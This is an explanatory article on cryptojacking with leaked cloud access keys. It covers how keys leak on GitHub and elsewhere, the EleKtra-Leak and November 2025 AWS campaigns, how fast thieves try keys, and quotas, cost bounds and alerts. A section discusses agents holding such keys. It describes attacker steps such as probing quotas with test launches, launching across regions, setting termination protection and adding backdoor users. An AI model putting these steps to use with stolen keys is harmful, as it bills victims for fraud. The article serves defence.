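# Cryptojacking with Leaked Cloud Keys and Its Lessons for Keys Held by AI Agents

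## Cloud keys, on-demand computing and cryptojacking

Cryptojacking is mining cryptocurrency without permission on computers that someone else owns or pays for. In the cloud it often begins with an access key, an identifier and a secret that let software act in a customer's account without a person logging in. Anyone with a suitable key can rent hundreds of machines in minutes, and the account's owner gets the bill. For more than a decade, programmers have leaked such keys by leaving them in public code repositories, and thieves have been collecting them for about as long. AI agents now use the same kind of key, so the history of these thefts and of cloud providers' responses is relevant to how to run agents.

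In one campaign that began in November 2025, thieves had mining software running within ten minutes of first getting into an account, according to *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. EC2 is the AWS service for renting virtual machines. The thieves used valid keys to start machines, which is an ordinary use of a cloud key, and did not exploit any flaw in Amazon's software.

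### Accounts, keys and permissions

A cloud account groups everything a customer rents from the provider, such as machines, storage and databases, and bills it to one payer. People usually manage the account through a website, while software sends requests directly to the provider and signs each one with an access key. AWS's *Manage access keys for IAM users* explains that the key has two parts, an access key ID and a secret access key, and that a request needs both. The signature proves that the sender has the key, but not that the owner wanted the sender to have it.

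AWS shows the secret only once, when the owner creates the key, so the owner has to save it somewhere, and the obvious place is a file. The shared credentials file that AWS's own tools use stores it in plain text. AWS tells customers to keep keys out of application files and project folders, but a programmer in a hurry can paste the key into the code and then publish the code with the key still in it.

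The damage a key can do depends on its permissions, the rules that say which actions its user may take on which resources. A key that can only read files from one storage folder is no use to a miner. On Azure, Microsoft's cloud, a thief needs an identity with the "virtual machine contributor" role, or a way to reach one that has it, according to Microsoft's account of these attacks. Thieves who start with less try to raise their permissions first. This is often easy, because in most of the cases Microsoft's incident responders investigated, the compromised user already had more permissions than their job required. The keys in the 2025 campaign on AWS had close to an administrator's permissions.

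The root user is the account owner's identity and can reach every service and resource in the account, including billing information. A root key grants all of that access, so AWS strongly advises customers never to create one. AWS's *SEC01-BP02 Secure account root user and properties* warns that in some cases security policies cannot constrain the root user at all.

Below the root user, the owner can create ordinary users, for people or for programs, and give each one a narrower set of permissions and up to two access keys. These are long-lived keys. They work until someone disables them, so if nobody notices the leak, a key that a programmer published in March can still start machines in November. (A root key lasts just as long.)

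Temporary credentials expire automatically. According to AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM*, they last from a few minutes to several hours and include, besides the identifier and secret, a security token that indicates when they expire. A program that needs more time requests a new set. AWS cannot revoke a set before it expires, but it keeps checking the set's permissions, as AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* notes. An owner who discovers a theft can therefore still remove those permissions.

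AWS recommends temporary credentials over long-lived keys. Leaks are a strong reason to use them, because credentials that a thief finds in a repository a month later will have expired. Temporary credentials do less against a thief who acts quickly. Ten minutes was enough in the 2025 campaign, and a machine started with valid credentials keeps running after they expire. Expiry also doesn't help much if the thief controls the program that requests the credentials, since that program can request new ones.

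### From a request to a charge

Provisioning means creating cloud resources through the provider's interface. AWS's *RunInstances* documents the single request needed to create a virtual machine. The sender names a disk image to start from and the minimum and maximum number of machines to launch. If AWS can't supply the maximum, it launches as many as it can above the minimum. The launch is also limited by the account's quota, the provider's cap on how much the account may have at one time. Most other settings are optional. If the sender doesn't pick a network, for instance, AWS uses the account's default one.

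Ordering hundreds of machines at once is normal. The manual for Amazon's Python library, AWS's *run_instances*, advises customers who want 500 machines to send five requests for 100 each, because the machines then start faster. A thief's script can send the same five requests, and to the system that receives them, they look much like those of a company preparing for a busy day.

The new machine first enters a "pending" state, which costs nothing. Once it is running, AWS charges for every second, with a minimum of one minute, even if the machine sits idle, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance state changes*. The charge for the machine stops when someone stops it or shuts it down for good. Providers quote prices by the hour for convenience, but they bill by the second. Salesforce's *Review the Amazon EC2 Instance Lifecycle and Pricing* gives the example of a machine that runs for 5 minutes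 and 38 seconds and is billed for 338 seconds.

If a machine costs $1 an hour, forgetting to turn one off over a weekend costs about $48, but running five hundred costs $500 in the first hour and $12,000 in the first day. The account owner pays nothing up front and may not see the charge while it is growing because of billing lag, the delay before a cost shows up in the account's billing data.

### Why thieves mine

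A thief with a few hundred rented machines can make money from them by mining cryptocurrency, which requires no buyer, ransom note or contact with the victim. Networks such as Monero's pay new coins to computers that solve puzzles by trial and error, and miners who contribute more computing power earn a larger share of the coins. Most miners join a pool, which combines the work of many machines and pays out often. According to the Monero Project's *Mining Monero*, miners who work alone can wait months for a reward. A thief who expects to lose the machines at any moment can't wait that long.

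Monero is well suited to cryptojacking on cloud machines. Its developers designed its mining puzzle to resist specialised hardware, and ordinary processors solve it much more efficiently than graphics cards do. *The Real Cost of Cryptomining* (Lang, 2022) points out that most cloud machines have no graphics card. Monero also hides payments, so investigators have trouble following the coins once they leave the pool.

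Microsoft often saw thieves on Azure choose machines with graphics cards, which are far better than ordinary processors at mining some coins other than Monero. In February 2023, an Nvidia A100 card mined one of these coins, from a surviving branch of Ethereum, about seven times as fast as the cheaper T4.

A paying customer would lose money by mining on cloud machines rented at list price. Lang, who worked at the cloud security company Sysdig, tested many machine configurations on AWS and found a median cost of about $11,000 to mine a single Monero coin, which was then worth around $200. Lang's team had traced about 40 coins, worth some $8,100, to the wallets of TeamTNT, a group that specialised in attacking cloud systems. Mining that many coins at AWS prices would cost more than $430,000, or $53 on the victims' bills for every dollar the group earned.

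The $430,000 is the researchers' estimate of what the computing would have cost, not a total from invoices. It could be too high because TeamTNT did much of its mining on servers that its victims were already running, where the extra cost may have been far smaller. It could also be too low because the researchers counted only the wallets they found, and there were probably more. The ratio is more useful because it describes what happens when a thief rents new machines at the standard price.

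The ratio has changed since 2022. InsideBitcoins' *Monero (XMR) Price, Chart & Market Cap* listed the coin at about $597 in autumn 2026, roughly three times the price in Lang's calculation. If mining a coin still cost $11,000, a thief would now earn $1 for every $18 added to the victim's bill. The cost has surely changed too, because each machine earns a smaller share of the coins when other miners add computing power, and EconoTimes' *Monero Hashrate Reaches 7.17 GH/s, 4.9% Below January Peak* (2026) shows the network close to its high for the year. An honest customer would break even only if the cost of mining a coin had fallen by about 95%, and nothing suggests that it has fallen that far.

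Because the victim pays for the machines, almost any income is profit for the thief, who has no reason to stop even when the victim loses fifty times what the thief gains. This gap makes cryptojacking an unusual kind of theft, since a car thief, for example, at least ends up with the car.

### Stolen keys, infected servers and free trials

The word cryptojacking covers several ways of getting out of paying, and they differ a great deal in how much the victim can lose.

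One method is to plant mining software on a server that the victim already runs, usually through a security hole or a careless setting. ITPro's *Cryptomining criminals are focusing on the cloud* reports that when the security company Trend Micro tried this on its own cloud machine, processor load rose from 13% to 100% and the estimated running cost rose from $20 to $130 a month. An increase that is a nuisance on one server becomes a real expense across a thousand. BetaNews' *Cryptojacking* points out that this kind of attack cannot grow beyond the capacity of the victim's existing machines.

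Another method is to abuse free trials. Cloud providers give new customers some free use, and abusers sign up to mine with it. The provider bears the cost instead of a customer, and Microsoft says the provider may be able to detect the abuse. A thief inside a paying customer's account is harder to spot, because the requests appear to come from a legitimate user who might well have a reason to rent more machines.

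A thief who steals a key with the right permissions can create new machines, so the victim's normal capacity doesn't limit the loss. A company with one small server can be billed for hundreds of large ones. In the 2025 campaign, the thieves set up 14 groups of machines, each with a starting target of 20 and a maximum of 999. That is 280 machines at the start and a maximum of nearly 14,000, though quotas would stop most accounts long before that. Microsoft has seen attacks on its customers run up more than $300,000 in fees. The Stack describes attackers creating their own machines at massive scale as the worst case.

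An attack that begins by infecting a cloud server can turn into one that uses stolen keys. A cloud server often holds temporary credentials so that its programs can use other services in the account. By 2022, TeamTNT's scripts were contacting the internal AWS address where a server can fetch these credentials. Sysdig's researchers believed that the group would use them, wherever the permissions allowed, to start more machines and mine more. The group's mining would then no longer be limited by the capacity of the infected server.

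### Keys in the hands of AI agents

An AI agent is a system that can make decisions and take actions towards a complex goal with limited human supervision. This definition is close to the one in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). An agent-held key is a credential that such an agent can read or use while it works.

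For example, a developer can put a small web application online from a laptop by typing "deploy this Express app to AWS" into a coding agent (Express is a common web framework). InfoQ's *AWS Launches Agent Plugins* (2026) describes a run in which the agent read the code, recommended services for the server, the database and the delivery of the pages, estimated the cost, wrote the configuration and deployed everything. AWS says this took under ten minutes, compared with hours by hand. Anthropic's *Deploy on AWS*, the listing for the same tool, says the tool picks small configurations by default and asks the user only when a choice is really ambiguous.

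The developer must first set up AWS's command-line tool with credentials, and these are the agent-held key. If they are a long-lived key, it is probably stored in the plain-text file that AWS warns about, where an agent that can open files on the laptop can read it. The key's permissions are also not limited to what the website needs. If the developer's own permissions are broad, the same key could start a hundred machines with graphics cards, and AWS would bill the developer's account for them just as it does for the site.

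Owners can narrow an agent's permissions. AWS offers a managed server through which agents can reach more than 15,000 actions, and an owner can write rules that apply only to requests arriving that way. These rules could let an agent view everything but change nothing, even if the developer behind it can make changes. AWS, which is promoting its own product, calls commands that an agent runs from a local terminal "impossible to attribute, govern, or audit".

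But an agent must be able to change some things to deploy a website, so somebody has to decide what it may change. For an ordinary program, the usual answer is least privilege, which means giving the key only the permissions the job needs. That works well if the owner knows in advance what the program will do. Booth and colleagues list as an open question how to apply the rule to an agent when nobody can fully predict at deployment which actions it will need to take.

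## From a leaked key to a mining fleet

A thief who gets a key with broad permissions can use scripts to do nearly all the work of launching a mining fleet (a group of rented machines started together to mine) in a few minutes. The best evidence of how this works comes from two investigations. In 2023, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, leaked keys on purpose and watched a thief use them. Two years later, AWS described the November 2025 campaign it had detected in its customers' accounts.

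### The stages of the theft

The theft begins outside the victim's account, where the thief's software searches public code for text formatted like a key. The owner usually can't notice this because nothing has happened in the account yet.

The thief leaves the first trace when trying the key. Often the thief starts by asking AWS which user the key belongs to, which confirms that the key still works. Further requests reveal what the user may do, which regions (groups of data centres in one part of the world) the account can use, and how many machines its quotas allow. These requests don't appear on a bill, but the account's log records them. A burst of them from an unfamiliar network is a good early warning.

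Then the thief launches machines in as many regions as the key can reach. An owner who checks only the region where the company's servers run may not notice dozens of machines starting on another continent. Start-up instructions in the launch request make each new machine download mining software, join a pool and start mining.

Some thieves also prepare for the owner to notice. They may lock the machines against deletion, or create a second user with its own key so that they still have access after the owner disables the stolen one.

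### EleKtra-Leak

Unit 42's *CloudKeys in the Air* describes EleKtra-Leak, a campaign in which a thief scanned public code repositories on GitHub for AWS keys and used them to mine Monero. Unit 42 believes the operation had been running since at least December 2020. The security company Intezer probably encountered the same thief in 2021. The thief it observed used the same customised mining software, but broke into servers whose owners had left Docker, a tool for running packaged programs, open to the internet.

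Anyone who finds an AWS key can work out which account it belongs to. The thief appeared to keep a blocklist of accounts whose keys leaked repeatedly, presumably because such accounts tend to belong to researchers. One of Unit 42's accounts ended up on the list. To keep watching the thief, the team wrote software that created a new AWS account for each trial, randomised its contents, and gave one of its users far more permissions than any real job would need. The software then copied a random public GitHub repository and put the user's key into a random file in the copy.

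The researchers deleted the key from the file right after publishing it, so that it would look less like bait. Git, the system GitHub uses to track changes, keeps old versions, so anyone who searched the history could still read the key. In the first trials, the team also wrote the keys in Base64, a standard text encoding that a programmer can reverse in seconds. Nobody found those keys, but the thief did find the ones the team later published in plain text.

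In one trial whose timeline Unit 42 published, AWS attached its quarantine policy, which prohibits certain actions, to the user whose key had leaked at 13:30:22. The thief's first request, for a list of regions, came just under four minutes later, at 13:34:15. AWS had reacted within two minutes of the leak, so the thief must have taken between four and six minutes to find the key and try it. Unit 42 gives the time as no more than five minutes.

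According to Unit 42, the quarantine would have stopped the attack. The researchers first left it in place and watched the thief test the key. To see the rest, they removed the quarantine and restored the user's broad permissions. The mining they then recorded shows what this thief does with a key that nobody has quarantined. A customer who leaked a key on GitHub that day would have been spared the mining if AWS had quarantined the key as quickly.

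With the permissions restored, the thief's script looked up the account's limits and available machine types, set up network rules, and launched several large machines (type c5a.24xlarge) in each region it could reach. It sent more than 400 requests in seven minutes through a virtual private network that hid its location.

The machines' start-up instructions had them download encrypted mining software from Google Drive. AWS's log records a launch but omits the start-up instructions, so Unit 42 had to recover them from the machines' disks. An account owner reading the log would have seen that large machines had appeared in unfamiliar regions, but not what they were doing.

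The instructions also contained the address of the thief's Monero wallet. The researchers used it to look up the thief's statistics at the mining pool, and counted 474 different miners using that wallet between 30 August and 6 October 2023. Unit 42 interprets these as 474 stolen AWS machines, which is right only if the thief used the wallet solely for AWS mining and each miner was a single machine. The same thief had probably mined on hijacked Docker servers two years earlier, so some of the 474 could have been such servers. The count also covers more than five weeks, so far fewer miners may have been running at any one time. The thief's earnings are unknown because Monero hides payments.

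If the quarantine stops this attack, the other machines must have come from somewhere else, even if there were far fewer of them than the count suggests. Unit 42 suspects that the thief also found keys that AWS had not detected, perhaps because their owners had exposed them somewhere other than GitHub.

### The campaign of November 2025

It is not publicly known how the thieves got their keys in the second case. AWS and The Hacker News (2025), which covered the campaign that December, both call the keys compromised, but AWS doesn't say who lost them or where. They might have come from a public repository, but this isn't documented. The ten minutes the thieves needed to get miners running are also counted from their first access to an account, while Unit 42 started timing when the key appeared on GitHub, so the two times aren't directly comparable.

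AWS first detected the campaign on 2 November. Its monitoring flagged the keys because they were being used from an unusual network and location, and for requests the accounts did not normally make. The thieves had first read each account's quotas to see how many machines they could start. They then sent several launch requests marked as tests. AWS answers a test request by reporting whether the user has permission, without launching anything, so the thieves could check each key's permissions without running up charges. AWS suggests that companies that never send test requests set an alarm for them, which would go off before the first machine starts.

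EleKtra-Leak used only virtual machines, as far as Unit 42 saw. The 2025 thieves also used containers, packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run. AWS can run containers for customers who have not rented a virtual machine. In some accounts the thieves set up more than 50 clusters, or groupings for containers. The sample request that AWS published is for 10 copies of the mining container, each with the maximum processor allowance. If every cluster received the same request, 50 clusters would run 500 copies. An owner who searched only for unfamiliar virtual machines would have missed all of these containers.

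The thieves uploaded the container to Docker Hub, a public library of such packages, on 29 October, four days before AWS noticed anything. It eventually passed 100,000 downloads. A single account running hundreds of copies may download the package many times, so the number of downloads doesn't measure the number of victims.

The thieves split their 14 groups of virtual machines between standard-price machines and "spot" machines, which are spare capacity that AWS sells at a discount and can take back. The two kinds have separate quotas, so ordering both allowed the thieves to start more machines. They used the spot groups for machines with graphics cards or machine-learning chips, and the standard groups for machines with ordinary processors. When the groups could grow no further, the thieves launched more machines one request at a time to use up any remaining quota.

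The attackers then switched on termination protection for every machine they had launched. This is an ordinary setting that keeps people from deleting an important server by accident. AWS refuses requests to delete the machine until the owner switches the setting off. Doing so is quick for one server but can take a while for several hundred, and an automatic clean-up tool that isn't prepared for the setting may fail.

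The thieves left two more things in the victim's account. One was a small program that anyone on the internet could run without logging in. The other was a new user with its own password and access key, and with permission to send email through AWS. AWS suspects that the thieves wanted this user for phishing. The user would have remained in the account even if the owner had disabled the stolen key and deleted every miner.

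### How soon someone tries a leaked key

The thief Unit 42 studied took about five minutes to find a key on GitHub. Other researchers have measured this delay in more places, and their results vary widely.

In *How Bad Can It Git?*, the earliest large study, Meli, McNiece and Reaves (2019) measured how fast a thief could find a key. They monitored GitHub through the site's search tool for almost six months from October 2017. To time the tool, they published a known piece of text once a minute for a day and searched until it appeared. The median wait was 20 seconds, and waits ranged from half a second to over four minutes. A single account that kept within GitHub's limits could see about 99% of the new files that matched their searches.

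AWS keys were easy to search for because their identifiers all began with the same four letters. The secret half of a key has no such marker, but Meli and colleagues found a matching secret within five lines of the identifier at least 80% of the time. They never used any of the keys, even to check that they worked, so their 20-second figure measures how quickly a key could be stolen, not how often this happened.

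To catch actual use, researchers publish decoy keys that look real and trigger an alert when someone tries them. The security consultancy Cybenari received its first alert from a decoy on GitHub after 127 seconds, according to ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds*. Comparitech's *AWS credentials found on Github and abused within 1 minute* reports an even faster case.

Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026) describes a larger test by a start-up that plans to sell repository monitoring. Codatus put 75 live AWS keys into private repositories and made each repository public for a fixed time, from 60 seconds to 12 hours. The earliest use came after 6 minutes, and most first visits came at about 8. No outsider reached the keys in the repositories that were public for only a minute. (AWS's quarantine took at least four and a half hours to arrive in this test, far longer than the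 two minutes that Unit 42 saw.)

Outsiders used the keys 139 times. One operation with two network addresses accounted for 126 of those uses, and it only checked repeatedly that the keys worked. Another 8 came from a single machine running a well-known secret scanner. Only one visitor went further, and it stopped at listing the account's machines and databases. Nobody tried to mine. The busiest visitor may have been collecting working keys for later, but the requests alone aren't enough to tell. Someone who tries a leaked key after eight minutes won't necessarily have a mining fleet running on it after ten.

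Taking down a leaked key doesn't help much, so the owner has to disable it. In Codatus's test, 38 of the 139 uses came after the repository had gone back to private, and Unit 42's thief found keys that the researchers had already deleted from the visible files. Meli and colleagues found that owners had removed 19% of leaked secrets after 16 days, but none of those who kept the repository had erased the secret from its history. Removing a secret without disabling it is still common. In 33% of the repositories with working secrets examined for Truffle Security's *Leaked and Still Live*, a developer had overwritten the file and left the secret valid.

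Outside GitHub, the results vary widely. Help Net Security's *The shocking speed of AWS key exploitation* (2024) describes a test in which the company Clutch Security spread keys across more than a dozen sites. Cybenari placed just one decoy in each of most places it tested, and Truffle Security, which makes secret-scanning software, put decoys on three code-hosting sites. The table gives the time until the first use, except in the last column, which gives the number of uses Truffle Security counted.

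| Where the key was | Clutch Security | Cybenari | Truffle Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | a few minutes | 127 seconds | 43 uses in the first hour |
| GitLab (code hosting) | 1 to 5 days | no use | 2 uses in the first hour |
| Bitbucket (code hosting) | not tested | no use | no use in 48 hours |
| npm (JavaScript packages) | no use | under 60 seconds | not tested |
| PyPI (Python packages) | several hours | 119 seconds | not tested |
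| Docker Hub (containers) | a few minutes | 6.9 days | not tested |
| Pastebin (text sharing) | several hours | 50 minutes | not tested |
| JSFiddle (code snippets) | 1 to 5 days | no use | not tested |

Keys leaked on GitHub were used quickly in every test. The results differ most for npm and Docker Hub, where one team saw a key used almost immediately and the other waited a week or never saw one used.

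### Why the results differ

Much of the gap between the code-hosting sites comes from how easily software can monitor them. GitHub publishes a feed of public activity that a scanner can check for new code every few minutes. GitLab offers a list of projects that a scanner can sort by recent activity, which takes more work. Truffle Security found no such filter on Bitbucket. GitLab also has fewer public repositories. ramimac.me's *Intentionally Leaking AWS Access Keys* (2024) reports no activity for a week after a leak there and suggests that thieves focus on the sites with more potential victims.

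The feed may also explain why so many keys leaked on GitHub are first used after five to eight minutes. In July 2018, three months after Meli and colleagues finished collecting data, GitHub began delaying every event by five minutes (*Public events API delayed by five minutes*, 2018). The notice gives no reason, but in ramimac.me's view the delay gives GitHub's own secret scanning a head start over thieves. peternovakdev, who posted the Codatus test, also concluded that the visitors were polling this feed.

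But key owners can't rely on this delay for protection. GitHub now warns that events can take from 30 seconds to 6 hours to appear in the feed, and the search tool that Meli and colleagues timed was separate from it. A thief who finds keys some other way doesn't have to wait for the feed, which could explain the one minute Comparitech reported.

Some of the fastest alerts don't come from thieves. For *What happens when you accidentally leak your AWS API keys?* (2024), Pack put a decoy key on GitHub in a repository that any researcher would recognise as a test, and received so many alerts within minutes that he turned them off. Nearly all of them came from one company. Pack explained in CyberWire's *Research Saturday 4.6.24* (2024) that the first came from AWS itself. GitHub sends AWS anything that looks like an AWS key, and AWS tries it to see whether it is real. Cybenari's alerts also sometimes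 named AWS as the source, so its 127 seconds may not be the time of a theft.

Something similar may have happened on npm. Cybenari's write-up, reposted as prog.world's *Where is the worst place to leave your secrets?*, points out that some legitimate services download and run every new package. If the package contains a program that uses the decoy key, running it sets off the alert. Cybenari doesn't think this explains everything, because one network address kept trying keys from packages on both npm and PyPI, which looks like deliberate collection. But it could partly explain why Cybenari's npm key was used in less than a minute and nobody touched Clutch's. The Docker Hub results have no comparable explanation. Cybenari had only one key there, so the week it took for someone to use it may have been luck.

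Small differences in how the owner exposes the key also matter. The thief Unit 42 studied missed every key encoded in Base64, although some scanners can decode it. Unit 42 guesses that the thief avoided those scanners because they raise too many false alarms. Another thief might tolerate the false alarms, so encoding a key in Base64 doesn't make it safe to expose.

On websites, a file's name and location seem to strongly affect whether and how soon a leaked key is used. Cybenari first put a decoy key in an out-of-the-way file, which attracted no one even though the site had a notice meant to lead web crawlers to it. After the decoy was moved to the top level of the site, it was first used in about two days. Pack hid one in the source of an online shop, where the first use took three days. At nelson.cloud, a decoy in a file called ".env", where programs commonly keep their passwords, was first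 used in about two minutes. Bots request that file name all over the web in case someone has uploaded it by mistake.

Decoys can also make exposure look safer than it is. Unit 42's thief skipped accounts that had leaked too often, and Truffle Security notes that some scanners recognise common decoy keys and leave them alone. A test that uses such keys can only catch thieves who don't check for them. The 48 hours without activity on Bitbucket could mean that nobody was looking, or that whoever was looking recognised the decoys. Unit 42 created new accounts to avoid this problem, so its five-minute figure is more convincing than most of the others, even though it concerns a single thief.

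### Old keys that still work

All of these tests involve fresh leaks, but leaked keys often keep working for years, so thieves can also use old ones. Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* reports that 88% of 10,616 AWS keys that had surfaced in public over the previous four years still worked when researchers re-tested them in August 2026. The 768 keys in the title each gave full control of a company's account. Among the 2,903 working keys with a readable creation date, the median age was five years, and only 25 were less than a month old.

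Yet most of these accounts don't seem to have been paying for mining fleets. The researchers could read the previous month's spending with 1,059 of the keys, and the median was three cents. Weak keys probably don't explain the low spending, because a narrowly limited key would lack permission to read an account's costs. Truffle Security describes the typical account as an abandoned experiment. Thieves may never have found its key, or AWS may have quarantined the user. Thieves may also have tried the key and found that the account's quota allowed too few machines to make mining worthwhile.

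## Quotas and the largest bill a key can run up

An account's quotas limit how many machines a thief can start with a stolen key. Quotas are the provider's caps on how much of each resource the account may have at one time. AWS sets default quotas separately in each region, and a launch request that would take the account over its quota fails without adding to the owner's bill.

### What a quota limits

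Permissions apply to a user, while a quota applies to the whole account. A user needs both permission and unused quota to launch a machine. Because everyone in the account shares the quota, a thief who uses it up also keeps the owner from starting new machines. Microsoft warns that a victim of cryptojacking may run short of machines for its own services.

A budget alert is a message the provider sends when recorded costs pass an amount the owner chose. The alert does not stop spending by itself, but the owner can attach an action to it. For example, AWS offers new customers an open-source tool that can stop or delete resources when costs pass a threshold, but by default it only sends a reminder.

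A spending cap limits the amount spent instead of the number of machines. AWS offers a strict one for Braket, its service for renting out quantum computers. A customer can set a maximum for each device, and AWS rejects any task that would cost more than the remaining budget (AWS, *Amazon Braket introduces spending limits feature for quantum processing units*, 2025). This is harder to do for virtual machines, because a machine can run for any length of time, so its final cost is unknown when it starts.

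A machine quota limits how fast an account can spend money, but not how much it spends in total. Ten machines running for a month cost as much as 300 running for a day.

### How AWS counts machines

AWS measures the quota in virtual processor cores, which it calls vCPUs. A "large" machine has 2 cores, a "4xlarge" has 16 and a "24xlarge" has 96. With a quota of 256 cores, a customer can run 32 machines with 8 cores each or 16 machines with 16 cores each, according to AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2*. Stopped machines don't count toward the quota.

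AWS used to set its quotas by number of machines. Bitnami's *Understand the default AWS limits* gives the old default as 20 per region. Counting machines is a poor way to limit costs because a 96-core machine uses the same amount of quota as a single-core one. AWS (2019) announced the change to counting cores in September of that year.

AWS also sorts machines into families of similar hardware, each with its own letter. Nine ordinary families share one quota, called Standard. The G and P families, which have graphics processors, and several other specialised families have separate quotas. A thief who has filled the Standard quota can therefore still start G machines if the account has any G quota. Spot machines, which are discounted spare capacity, have another set of quotas, which AWS's *Spot Instance quotas* lists by family.

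These quotas all apply separately in each region, so machines running in Ireland don't reduce the number the account can start in Tokyo. An account with a Standard quota of 1,152 cores in each of 15 regions can run 17,280 cores at once, even if its owner has only used one region.

AWS publishes conflicting defaults for new accounts. The European Sovereign Cloud version of its user guide, for a separate cloud serving European customers, lists a default of 5 cores for the Standard quota and zero for every specialised family, including G and P. But *Amazon EC2 FAQs* lists 1,152 cores for Standard and 128 each for G and P, with a note that new accounts may start lower.

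The higher figures go back to 2019, when the newsletter Last Week in AWS calculated that 1,152 cores were enough for 12 of the 96-core machines. AWS may not have updated the FAQ, though the defaults in the European cloud could also differ from those elsewhere. Owners can check their account's actual quotas in each region in the AWS console.

Five cores are enough for a thief to run one four-core machine and one single-core machine, but with a G and P quota of zero, the thief can't start any machine with a graphics card.

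### Google Cloud and Azure

Google Cloud also counts cores by region, and most of its machine types have separate quotas. But some new accounts have an extra quota that covers all regions together. Google Cloud's *Allocation quotas* gives the example of a customer with 48 cores left in one region but only 32 left overall, who can start only 32. Once a thief has used up the overall quota, moving to another region doesn't help. New accounts also have an all-regions quota for graphics processors.

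On Azure, each region has a quota for all machines together and another for each machine family. Microsoft's *Check vCPU quotas* explains that Azure blocks any new machine that would exceed either one. Microsoft's *Quota operations guide* lists a default of 20 cores per region for pay-as-you-go customers. The default for customers with an Enterprise Agreement, a contract for large organisations, is 350 cores per region in total and 350 for each family. With that agreement, a thief who fills one family's default quota has also filled the region's, whereas on AWS the other families' quotas would still be open.

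| Provider | Default for ordinary machines | Default for machines with graphics processors | Quota across all regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, user guide | 5 cores per region | 0 | none listed |
| AWS, FAQ | 1,152 cores per region, possibly fewer for new accounts | 128 cores per family and region | none listed |
| Azure, pay as you go | 20 cores per region | within the regional total | none listed |
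| Azure, Enterprise Agreement | 350 cores per region | within the regional total | none listed |
| Google Cloud | varies by project | varies by project | yes, for graphics processors on new accounts and for cores on some of them |

A quota increase on Azure can weaken the regional limit, because when a customer asks for more cores in one virtual machine family, Microsoft raises that region's total by the same amount. Other regions keep their old quotas.

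### Calculating the upper bound

Quotas make it possible to calculate the most that a thief's machines can cost. For one family in one region, the maximum is the quota in cores, times the highest hourly price per core in that family, times the number of hours until someone shuts the machines down. Adding up the results for every family and region gives the upper bound for the account:

B = Σ (Q × p × T)

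Here B is the largest possible charge for running machines, Q is the quota, p is the price per core per hour, and T is the time in hours. Spot quotas count as extra families in the sum. If a quota rises while the machines are running, Q has to be the higher figure. The regional total on Azure or an all-regions quota on Google Cloud may lower the sum.

Suppose a thief runs 96-core machines, the size used in EleKtra-Leak, for 24 hours. This example assumes that each machine costs $4 an hour and that the account can use 15 regions. Both are round numbers, since prices vary by model and region, and accounts differ in the regions they can use. At $4 an hour, each core costs $1 a day.

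| Standard quota per region | 96-core machines per region | Cost in one region | Cost in 15 regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 cores | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| 32 cores, if the thief settles for smaller machines | 0 | $32 | $480 |
| 1,152 cores | 12 | $1,152 | $17,280 |

A quota of 32 cores blocks every request for a 96-core machine, so a script that requests only that size fails. A thief who reads the quota first, as the thieves did in November 2025, can instead start a 32-core machine in each region, for a maximum bill of $480 a day. With a quota of 1,152 cores, the maximum is 36 times as high.

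A low quota also makes the account less attractive to thieves. As calculated earlier, each dollar mined adds $18 to $53 to the bill, so a thief who ran up $480 a day would earn between $9 and $27. With the higher quota, the thief would earn between about $330 and $960 a day. Some thieves will still take the $9, because a script costs almost nothing to run.

The example includes only ordinary machines at standard prices. Any G or P quota adds to the total. Machines with graphics processors usually cost much more per core, so a G or P quota of 128 cores could add far more to the bill than 128 ordinary cores would.

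### What the upper bound leaves out

The formula covers only the charges for running machines. Data transfer and storage, including the disks attached to the machines, cost extra, and many other services charge by the request. A thief who uses a stolen key to run AI models, for instance, may start no machines, so machine quotas don't limit the cost. Those quotas also don't cover containers that run without a rented virtual machine, like those in the November 2025 campaign.

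Long-term purchases are another gap. According to the FAQ, an account can buy 20 Reserved Instances, which give a discount in return for a commitment to pay for a year or more. A miner gains little from them, but someone who wanted to hurt the owner could buy them to create charges that continue after every machine has stopped.

The bound has a minor exception even for running machines. If a script repeatedly starts machines and stops them after ten seconds, AWS charges the one-minute minimum each time, while the stopped machines free up quota for new ones. AWS can then bill for more machine time than the quota would otherwise allow. Miners have no reason to do this, but a faulty script might.

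### Cost alerts and launch alerts

The quota limits how much the machines can cost per hour, so the rest of the bill depends on how quickly the owner notices them. An owner who relies on cost data may notice late. AWS billing data can lag by up to 24 hours, and AWS Budgets, which sends spending alerts, uses the same delayed data, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*. *How to Cap AWS Spending When AWS Has No Hard Limit*, a December 2026 guide from the consultancy Convective, says AWS updates the Budgets data up to three times a day. Google Cloud's actual costs usually appear within a day but sometimes take longer.

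In the example with 1,152 cores in each of 15 regions, the machines cost $720 an hour. If a thief starts them at noon on Monday and the cost data is 24 hours behind, the owner gets the first alert at about noon on Tuesday, when the machines have already cost $17,280. If the owner then needs an hour to shut everything down, the total is $18,000, of which 96% built up before the alert. Even with a lag of eight hours, the share would be 89%. (If the owner ignored the alert for a week, most of the loss would come afterwards, so a late alert is still worth having.)

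A lower alert threshold doesn't solve this. At $720 an hour, the machines' charges pass a $100 threshold in a little over eight minutes, but the alert still can't go out until the data arrives.

AWS's activity log, CloudTrail, records a launch within minutes. If an alert based on the log reaches the owner after ten minutes and the shutdown again takes an hour, the machines cost $840 instead of $18,000. Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant quoted by InfoQ, recommends alerts for launches of large machines, with budget alerts as a safety net. When an AI agent ran up charges while scanning a hobbyist network called DN42, its operator learned of the spending only a day later, from a card charge.

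Launch alerts work best for owners who rarely launch machines. A company that launches hundreds every morning would get too many alerts, so it has to look for unusual launches. In the attacks that Microsoft investigated, the signs included users who had never created a machine before, graphics processors in an account that had never used any, and launches in unfamiliar regions. Even a well-chosen alert does little good if it arrives overnight and nobody reads it until morning.

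For this reason, Schmidt also recommends using a rule, which AWS calls a service control policy, to forbid expensive machine families in the accounts where agents or programs work. The rule limits permissions without changing the quota, and it works even when no one is awake to respond.

### Spending caps for machines

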